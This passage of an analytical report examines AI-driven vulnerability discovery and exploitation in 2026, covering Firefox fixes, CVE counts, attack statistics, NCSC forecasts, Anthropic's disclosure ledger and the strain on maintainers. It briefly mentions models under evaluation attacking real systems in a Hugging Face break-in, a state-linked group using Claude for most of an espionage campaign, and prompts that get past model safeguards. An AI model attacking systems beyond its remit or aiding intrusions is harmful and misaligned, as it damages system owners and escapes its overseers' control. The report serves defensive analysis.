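A separate count by Epoch AI (2026) also shows the surge in disclosures. The 21 software makers and open-source projects it covers disclosed about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. The count isn't fully independent evidence, since it draws on the same public CVE records as Mosk's study. It also includes firms outside his Glasswing group, such as Oracle and Adobe, and Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws.

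The rise later spread well beyond the early partners. Epoch AI's monthly total for all organisations that issue CVE identifiers rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. High and critical flaws made up 48% of the January total and 46% of the November total, so the extra disclosures don't seem to be mainly trivial.

### Firefox as a closer look

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also had early access and published much more detail than the 13 firms did. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

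| How the flaw came to light | Flaws fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The table attributes about three quarters of the fixes to Mythos Preview, which a CVE count could not have shown. Mozilla groups flaws it finds internally, so 316 of the flaws it fixed in Firefox 150 appear under three CVE identifiers. If a firm changed how it groups flaws, its CVE count could rise or fall sharply without any change in its security.

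An earlier effort with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The increase from 22 to 271 is only partly due to the stronger model, because Mozilla had also built better software for running it. That software has the model write and run a test to trigger each suspected flaw, which eliminates most of the false alarms that had made earlier AI searches impractical.

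Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases a high rating on the kind of flaw, without checking whether an attacker could exploit it. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates each website behind further barriers. Mozilla's logs show the model repeatedly trying a route that an earlier redesign had closed. That one change had protected Firefox against a whole family of attacks, without Mozilla having to find each flaw separately.

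Mozilla made about 17 times its usual monthly number of fixes, but more than 100 people contributed code and many worked long days. A volunteer project could not do this, and it's unclear how long Mozilla could keep it up.

Mozilla has also changed its terms for outside researchers who look for flaws in Firefox. It now pays bounties only for reports that include a simple test that reproduces the flaw. It also extended the period it reserves for its internal tools to seven days, after some researchers found flaws before those tools did. Changes like these could push researchers towards other developers' software even if their skills haven't declined.

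Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws, which is reassuring because it suggests that AI isn't uncovering wholly new kinds of flaw. Mozilla also concluded that the defects in Firefox are finite and that defenders can now find them all. This second conclusion is a prediction, and a few weeks later Mozilla said that it had not yet found them all. It plans to have AI models scan each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would catch some new flaws before they reach users.

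## Attack records: exploitation statistics and incident reports

Attackers exploited about as many of the Glasswing firms' flaws after April 2026 as before. But those firms are a small, well-staffed part of the software industry, and most victims of attacks are operators such as the hospital. Records of real attacks cover far more organisations. Security companies and governments mostly collect these records while doing other work, and each collection method misses different attacks.

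### How people count attacks

Attack records most often count exploited flaws, as the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues do. A flaw gets one entry whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand, so a catalogue doesn't measure the number of victims. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that merges several catalogues, warns that its dates show when a catalogue first listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Catalogues also leave out exploited flaws if nobody has noticed the attacks that used them.

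Researchers put decoy servers, or honeypots, on the internet for attackers to find. Nobody has a legitimate reason to break into one, so an attack is easy to recognise. But these decoys mostly attract attacks on internet-facing products. The decoys in Zero Day Clock's data have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the catalogued flaws. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple's products.

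Catalogues and decoys aren't independent either. In November 2026 VulnCheck published many of the more than 100 new flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies of the program as decoys in seven countries, and that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within a day of their getting CVE identifiers. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses, and VulnCheck had automatically added eight OpenEMR flaws to its catalogue. CISA's catalogue had none of them. The count for the same events therefore varies with the source and with whether it counts attacks, addresses or flaws. VulnCheck's total also depends partly on which programs it chooses to run as decoys.

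Incident responders, such as Google's subsidiary Mandiant, investigate break-ins for clients. They can often work out how an intruder got into a real company, which decoys can't show. But they only see victims that noticed the break-in and could afford to hire them.

Regulators in many countries require organisations to report breaches of personal data. These reports count victims, including small ones, but leave out attacks that don't affect personal data. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also produce hundreds of reports.

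None of these methods reliably shows whether the attacker used AI, because server logs can look much the same whether a person or a model chose the commands. Baines describes the tools used against OpenEMR as "purpose-built (or AI-built)", which is probably as much as anyone could tell from the decoys.

### How much exploitation has grown

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two thirds in the monthly rate. Woollacott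 (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, possibly because Google compared the same eight months of each year.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, reaching 100,222. A separate tally, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. In September, experts had projected 96,000 for the full year. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

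VulnCheck also says that the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%. At that share, the number of exploited flaws would roughly double along with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. An IT team that treats every exploited flaw as an emergency would then have roughly twice as many emergencies, if the software it runs is typical.

Whether the number really doubled depends on what the 1.4% covers. If it covers flaws disclosed in 2026, the final number may be even higher, because attackers have had only a few weeks to use those disclosed in October. A share of all flaws ever disclosed would barely move in one year whatever attackers did. Suppose attackers have exploited 4,200 of 300,000 older flaws, or 1.4%. If they then exploit only 1,000 of 100,000 new flaws, the overall share falls to 1.3%, which most people would still call steady.

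The table compares the monthly rates that the different figures imply.

| What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | Change in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws of any age newly listed as exploited (Zero Day Clock) | 852 | 674 in eight months | up 19% |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited in the same period (Google) | 127 | 141 in eight months | up 67% |
| 1.4% of all disclosures (calculated from VulnCheck's share) | about 670 | about 1,400 by 13 November | up 140% |

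Zero Day Clock's sources include VulnCheck's catalogue, so its much smaller rise is a reason to doubt that exploitation had doubled by August. Google's count includes only flaws that attackers used in the same period they were disclosed, so it would rise if attackers started using new flaws sooner, even if they used no more of them overall.

Exploitation therefore probably rose in 2026, but up to August it rose less than disclosures, whose monthly rate was up about 80%. This is consistent with what a VulnCheck researcher concluded in July, that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

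The growth is also uneven. In Zero Day Clock's data, new listings for web publishing tools and plugins rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while those for operating systems hardly changed (6.9 to 7.3). Part of the rise may be because websites are easy to imitate with decoys that record attacks. But growth in attacks on plugins is still worrying, because plugins often come from very small teams.

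In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that severity scores aren't enough, so security teams should set priorities by evidence of exploitation, the exposure of their systems and the likely effect on the business. The data mostly support this. Attackers exploit critical flaws about three times as often as high-severity ones, but 61% of the flaws they exploit are rated below critical.

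### Time to exploit

Time to exploit is the gap between the publication of a fix and the first observed attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) collects the averages Mandiant and Google have published over the years.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A negative average means that attacks began, on average, before the fix came out. Prompt patching can still help in that case. If attackers first exploit six flaws 25 days before the fix and four flaws 20 days after it, the average is −7 days, but an organisation that updates within 20 days of the fix is still protected against four of the ten.

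The average can also improve while security gets worse. If attackers in the example start exploiting ten more flaws, each four days after its fix, the average moves from −7 to −1.5 days. Defenders would appear to have gained time, but they would face twice as many exploited flaws and have only four days to patch each new one. Google attributes the rise in exploitation in 2026 to the rapid use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". *The find-fix asymmetry* projects an average of −10 days for 2026, which may well be wrong if Google is right.

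Google's example is a flaw in remote access software made by BeyondTrust. An AI research agent found the flaw without human help, and its finders disclosed it. Within four days one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more were doing so by the end of the week. Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes than to discover zero-days.

The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That percentage counts only flaws that attackers used. Combined with VulnCheck's 1.4%, it would mean that attackers use about 1% of all flaws within a week of disclosure. Figures for a recent quarter can also overstate the speed of exploitation, because the data don't yet include flaws that attackers will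 first use months later.

Still, with 10,000 flaws a month, one in a hundred is 100 a month, and repair has not sped up to match. *The find-fix asymmetry* puts the time to repair serious flaws in web applications at about 48 to 76 days, with little change over the years, so the hospital's seven weeks would be about normal.

### Attacks by people using AI

Statistics on exploited flaws give little information about who is attacking or how much of the work AI does. Reports of individual incidents are the best evidence on both. These incidents are attacks by people who use AI as a tool, unlike cases such as the Hugging Face break-in, in which models under evaluation attacked real systems.

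In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The company could see this because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' machines, and might never have learned how much a model had done.

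The case shows how much labour AI can save a skilled group, but the group still had to choose the targets and check the results. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had cited several analyses by AI companies of criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations.

In May Google found that a criminal group had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit and planned to use it against many victims at once. The Next Web reports that Google worked with the software's maker and that the mass attack was averted. The case is good evidence that criminals can use AI to find such flaws, but a single exploit doesn't support the outlet's conclusion that they are now doing so "at scale".

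The security firm GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, traced a campaign against the print management software PaperCut that covered 395 organisations in 48 countries. A campaign of this size may add only an entry or two to a catalogue of exploited flaws, or none if the flaws are already listed. If AI mainly lets attackers use the same flaws against more victims, much of the harm won't appear in the exploitation statistics.

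Amazon found that attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP before its maintainers had released the fix, so even an operator that installs every update on the day it appears would have been exposed. Three parties had reported one PHP flaw within six weeks, so attackers could plausibly have found it independently too, though a leak would have looked much the same from outside.

### Why officials changed their account in November

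On 22 September Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes much the same position on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attacks had apparently been rising for two months while officials were still saying they couldn't see an increase.

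Part of the explanation is that the annual review, which includes NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), covers the year to 31 August, and the rise began in September. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the officials who launched the review in November presumably knew about more recent incidents.

A better explanation is that the statements were about different things. In early November, officials saw no increase in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. NCSC's later announcement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), was about incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models run attacks and were originally built for authorised security testing. Those attacks used old weaknesses, so they could increase a great deal without attackers exploiting a larger number of flaws.

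Some delay was also inevitable, because victims have to notice and report an attack, and investigators have to realise that incidents in different industries involve the same tools. It could easily take until November to link a late September attack to others. Once the NCSC knew what to look for, it would have recognised more cases, which may explain some of the increase. The agency gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the rise was.

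Reports from other countries make it unlikely that recognition explains everything. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring. These are the only figures here that count victims, and they rose far more than any count of exploited flaws. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports don't establish this, and some may share a cause. *Newsweek* reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

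### Old weaknesses and known tools

Much of the case against alarm comes from the NCSC. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses exploited in the autumn attacks were new, and that the AI agents used common tools a typical attacker would already have. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

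Exploitation was also getting faster before AI could have been the main cause. The average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023, when models could do little of this work. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that far too many significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place". Even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws that already have fixes. On this view, the problem predates AI, and an organisation that buys an AI defence product before it installs its updates is wasting its money.

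The record also contains a good deal of exaggeration. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of publicly posted exploit code. By mid-August its researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, a monthly rate about 40% higher than in 2025. But fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, and the team's most frequent reason for rejecting a posting on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no exploit. Vendors also have an interest in raising alarm. Google's post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announces a shift to autonomous attacks and promotes the company's own AI defence service.

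This argument is strong on what defenders should do but weaker on how many of them will be attacked, because the speed and cost of attacks affect who gets attacked even if the weaknesses stay the same. The NCSC points out that a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes".

Suppose 100,000 organisations are connected to the internet and 5% of them have left such a key exposed. A human team that can examine 20 organisations a month finds one victim a month on average. With AI agents, it examines 2,000 and finds 100. A hundred teams using AI agents would examine each organisation about every two weeks, whereas a hundred human teams would need about four years to examine them all once. The weakness and the tools have not changed, but an exposed key that might once have gone unnoticed for years will now probably be found within a month.

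The claim that good practice would have prevented the attacks also describes what organisations could do, and many don't do it, as the low share of UK businesses with a two-week update policy suggests. They avoided harm partly because attackers had limited time, a protection that Murphy and Stone expected AI to remove.

Noise is also less reassuring than it seems, because a detectable attack still succeeds if nobody is watching the alerts. An attacker who can easily break in somewhere else has little reason to be careful. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

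So the sceptics are right that most organisations need better basic security more than they need new technology. But the same facts imply that poorly secured organisations have become more likely to be attacked. The autumn reports are what one would expect if that had begun to happen, though they aren't conclusive because none of them compares poorly secured organisations with well-secured ones.

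### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Whitehouse quotes its four main judgements. The table adds the fixed ranges of probability that UK intelligence analysts assign to phrases such as "highly likely".

| Judgement for 2028 | NCSC's wording | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
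| Many systems will still be vulnerable to AI tools that find and exploit weaknesses | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will apply AI to known flaws in the infrastructure's old technology, and to openings that its new AI tools create | Likely | 55–75% |

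The first judgement is not very informative, since many systems would probably still be vulnerable in 2028 without AI. The reasoning behind it is more interesting. The NCSC expects attackers to become less cautious about losing access to a system because they will be able to replace lost access so easily.

The ransomware forecast is the easiest to check, if investigators can tell whether AI powered the malware. The judgement about old technology looks cautious after the FBI's warning, although the FBI described attacks on infrastructure in general and did not say that attackers got in through old equipment.

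In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more state and non-state attackers the ability to break into systems. The spread of cheap open models and ready-made frameworks in autumn 2026 is good evidence that this was right, but it provides little evidence about the agency's accuracy on harder questions, such as how many attacks there will be.

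The NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but it says they will need investment and discipline to use it. The UK government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. It also plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

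## Disclosure records: whether found flaws get fixed

The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly used weaknesses that operators could have removed themselves. But operators can do little about a newly found flaw until the maker fixes it, and disclosure records show how long that takes. Anthropic (2026) publishes probably the most detailed record of flaws found by AI, a dashboard that tracks its models' findings in open-source software from discovery to fix.

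### From finding to fix

A model first produces a candidate flaw, which may be a crash or just a theory about how the code could fail. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a private report to the project's maintainers. Several candidates can come from one mistake, so somebody also has to remove duplicates. The maintainers check the report again, write and release a fix, and decide whether to publish an advisory. Operators then install the fix.

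The counts below are Anthropic's, except for the duplicates, which come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| Step | Who does it | Count at 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Claude models | 37,966 |
| Validation | Outside security firms | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed |
| Removing duplicates | Anthropic | 1,654 |
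| Private report | The firms, or Anthropic directly | 5,087 |
| Reply | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix | Maintainers | 629 |
| Publication | Maintainers and those who assign identifiers | 733 identifiers |
| Installation | Operators | unknown |

Nearly every step after the first still depends on people. Models can help with some of them, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits Anthropic to including a draft fix where its tools produce one. But the outside firms have reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck. Of the 6,009 findings the firms confirmed, only 1,862 have reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and others are real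 flaws that nobody has had time to report. The dashboard doesn't show how many are in each group.

The other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the outside check. Some projects ask for this, and since October they can enrol in a service that sends them the model's reports directly. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition is sensible because maintainers who use the service have to validate the reports themselves.

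### VulnCheck's review of the ledger

The ledger behind the dashboard has 7,349 entries. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, reviewed it, and Poireault (2026) reports his breakdown in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had marked 217 findings as fixed and reported another 4,866 to maintainers. It had yet to report 193, and the rest were duplicates or findings it had withdrawn. Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled, since the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November while the number of candidates grew by almost 12,000.

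The figure of 217 is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, but the ledger lists only 217 of those as "fixed". The dashboard count also kept rising while the ledger nearly stalled. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in September, so that count rose by 208 while the ledger gained 15. It's unclear why the ledger lags so far behind.

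Still, the 629 patches cover only 12% of the reports. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. The patched share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched has tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Over those five months, the total grew by about 650 reports a month, while maintainers patched about 100 a month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models this kind of growing backlog. Many of the reports are recent, however, and maintainers may yet deal with them.

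Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of duplicates on the dashboard rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, mostly because Anthropic had counted the same bugs more than once, and had often reported them more than once too. Garrity misreads this rise as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic withholds them. His September review has better evidence of rediscovery in the 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

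There is reason to be wary of Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%. The rate covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it counts a real bug as a success even if the maintainers already knew about it or don't intend to fix it. Claude also overrates severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The true gap may be larger, because maintainers typically rate a bug only when they publish an advisory, which they are less likely to do for a trivial one.

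VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search of its own, both have some interest in the dispute. KIberblick reported 120 findings to 15 projects, after checking each one and attaching a reproducible proof, and says that 80% now have fixes. It averaged 8 reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5. If careful checking explains the difference in fix rates, the quality of reports matters more than their number. But KIberblick may have picked responsive projects, and Anthropic's reports went to software that many other people are also searching.

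### The load on maintainers

The best account of this load comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool included in a vast number of other products. In September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2025). Checking a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually involved several members. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes a stretch in October 2026 with about 10 new reports a day, about twenty times the September 2025 rate.

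Much of this work produces no confirmed flaw. VulnCheck reports that of 34 findings from Anthropic that curl had published, the team rejected 19, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess the other 9. These results don't contradict the 94.2% if VulnCheck is right that the reports came through the service without human review. But they show that maintainers who accept such reports may have to check many that they end up rejecting.

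The curl team can't ignore the flood of reports, because some of the flaws are real. Its 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, including one rated high severity, only the third to get that rating from curl since 2021. Minor flaws are a harder problem. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes AI-found flaws that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use. If curl refuses to give such a flaw a CVE identifier, the finder can appeal and get one from somebody else.

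Since 26 October, curl has therefore handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help check the reports and fixes. He accepts that attackers will get slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws, and sees no way to avoid it.

The curl project has also stopped paying for reports. Bug bounties made sense when few people could find flaws. Now that models find them easily, a bounty mostly brings in more reports for the same few people to check, which is presumably also why Mozilla tightened its bounty terms. Yet reports to curl kept rising after the rewards ended, so money can't be the main cause of the increase.

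Some of the people who fix flaws are also leaving. One member of curl's security team stepped down in October, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop work on it in April 2027, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Stenberg doesn't blame AI reports for either departure.

In a May passage quoted on longform.social, Anthropic acknowledged the strain, writing that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. It now promises to agree a pace with a project before sending it large volumes of reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a fund with $35 million in credits for using its models, on top of its earlier donations. The credits can pay for a model to draft fixes or sort reports, but not for the time volunteers spend deciding whether the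 model is right.

### Identifiers and the database behind them

The CVE catalogue has kept up fairly well with the growing number of reported flaws, because hundreds of organisations can assign identifiers and assigning each one takes little work. Its funding is less secure, and in April 2025 the US government's contract for running the catalogue came within hours of lapsing.

A hospital can do little with a flaw's identifier unless it also knows which products the flaw affects and how bad it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds this information to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST now adds details only for the flaws it considers riskiest. For other flaws, operators have to get these details from software makers or companies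 such as VulnCheck.

Many fixed flaws never get a CVE. Anthropic's ledger includes 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some maintainers shipped a fix without publishing anything. A hospital whose scanning software relies on CVE records wouldn't learn that the updates that fix flaws without one matter for security.

### Why large makers look so different

Some large companies are fixing more flaws than ever, while volunteers struggle. Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year (Brian Krebs, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026), and its November release also contained at least 1,000 fixes (Kershaw, *This Week In Security*, 2026). Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), compared with 629 patches in other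 people's software. Part of the difference may be that an "issue" can be much smaller than a vulnerability, but a company can also tell its engineers to fix code it owns.

This seems to clash with the ledger, as does the finding in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that firms with early access fixed reported flaws as fast as before. But the ledger covers open-source flaws that Anthropic reports, not those that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products. The two records describe largely different groups, and it's unsurprising that the group with salaried engineers does better.

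The study also measures delay only for flaws that have become public. Suppose a maker finds 100 flaws a month, fixes all of them and publishes each after 30 days. A new model then raises the number found to 300 a month, but the maker can fix only 150. If it still takes 30 days for each flaw it fixes, a study of published flaws will show no slowdown, even though the unpublished backlog grows by 150 a month. The maker might also fix flaws with an outside deadline first, and those are the ones the study timed.

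The records for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have the same gap. The kernel's maintainers issue thousands of CVEs a year because they assign one to almost any repaired bug that might affect security. They normally do so only after the fix is released, so nearly every entry is a fixed flaw, and the count doesn't show how many reports are still unresolved.

### When to publish

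Publishing a flaw can put users at risk, even when a fix exists. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* that in November 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, within nine hours of the flaw's disclosure. But keeping a flaw secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it, and gives a slow maker no reason to hurry. Disclosure deadlines are a compromise between these risks.

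Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's standard deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will move to 30 days in two stages.

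| Finder or project | Time before a flaw becomes public without a fix |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days |
| Anthropic, reports made from January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, 45 days otherwise |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days |
| curl, since 26 October 2026 | None if low or medium; serious flaws stay private until the fix |

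Anthropic's target is 7 days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic may extend the ordinary deadlines by 14 days when a maintainer is making progress.

Anthropic shortened the deadline because AI has made rediscovery more likely, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. That reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose finders have privately reported 1,000 flaws, and makers fix 400 of them within 30 days and 800 within 90. At the rate in the RAND study, outsiders would secretly discover about 3 of the 1,000 in 30 days and 9 in 90. The shorter deadline would prevent about 6 of these discoveries, but 400 more flaws would become public before makers fixed them. Even if rediscovery were ten times as common, the shorter deadline would prevent only about 58 discoveries.

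Shorter deadlines therefore make sense mainly if they get flaws fixed faster. Anthropic argues that AI can help makers write fixes, and a company with engineers to spare could probably meet a 30-day deadline. Maintainers who have patched 12% of the flaws reported to them probably can't, and a shorter deadline may mainly make more of their unfixed flaws public.

According to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, and will start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027. A large share of its reports will be more than 90 days old by then, because it had sent most of them by early October.

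A finder can also publish in stages. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a fix, down from 45, before it releases the full technical details, to give operators time to update. The delay protects them less than it used to, because a model can now work out an exploit from the fix itself within hours. It still hinders attackers who lack such a model or the skill to use it.

Maintainers can warn operators before a fix comes out. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, in October, curl's maintainers announced a week ahead that a release would fix a serious flaw, but withheld the details until release day. Operators could plan for the update, while attackers learned little beyond the fact that a serious flaw existed.

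### Proving a finding without revealing it

Secrecy also makes a finder's claims hard to check, as Schneier complained in the spring. The ledger partly answers him with cryptographic commitments.

Anthropic writes a document about each finding that gives the project, the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it. It then runs the document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the document changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text. Anthropic publishes only the string at first. When the disclosure period ends, it also publishes the document, so anyone can run the same function and check whether the strings match.

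A match proves that Anthropic had written that exact document by the time the string appeared, but not that the flaw is real or that nobody else knew about it. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the string first appeared, so only a saved copy of the ledger can confirm them. Anthropic commits only to findings that it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders have no way to check many of the 37,966 candidates.

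The method does make it harder to hide failures. Hashes stay in the ledger permanently, so if Anthropic committed to thousands of weak findings and revealed only the best, the rest would remain visible as withdrawn or unexplained entries. But operators such as the hospital can't use a hash to protect themselves, because it doesn't even name the affected program.

### Legal duties to report

Private deadlines are voluntary, but some governments require software makers to report flaws. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. These duties apply from 11 September 2026.

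China's two-day rule is much broader than the EU's because it also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. If attackers use about 1.4% of disclosed flaws, the EU duty applies to roughly one in 70, and attackers already know about those. The Chinese ministry receives the other 69 as well, often before a fix exists, and critics fear that China's intelligence services could use them in the meantime. Security experts raised a similar objection to the draft EU rule, since any central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, but the EU's collection should be far smaller.

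Neither law sets a number of days for fixing a flaw, so faster reporting won't necessarily lead to faster fixes. A less noticed part of the EU law may help volunteers more. From December 2027, a company that finds a flaw in a component it uses must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. In the library example, the company behind the document viewer would have to send its fix to the two volunteers. Developers who don't supply their software commercially are mostly exempt from the EU law's duties.

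### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI models also have flaws. For example, some prompts can get past a model's safeguards or make it reveal private data. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that outsiders who find such flaws have no reporting process as well developed as coordinated disclosure is for software. They may not know whom to tell, and some fear that the developer will close their account or sue them.

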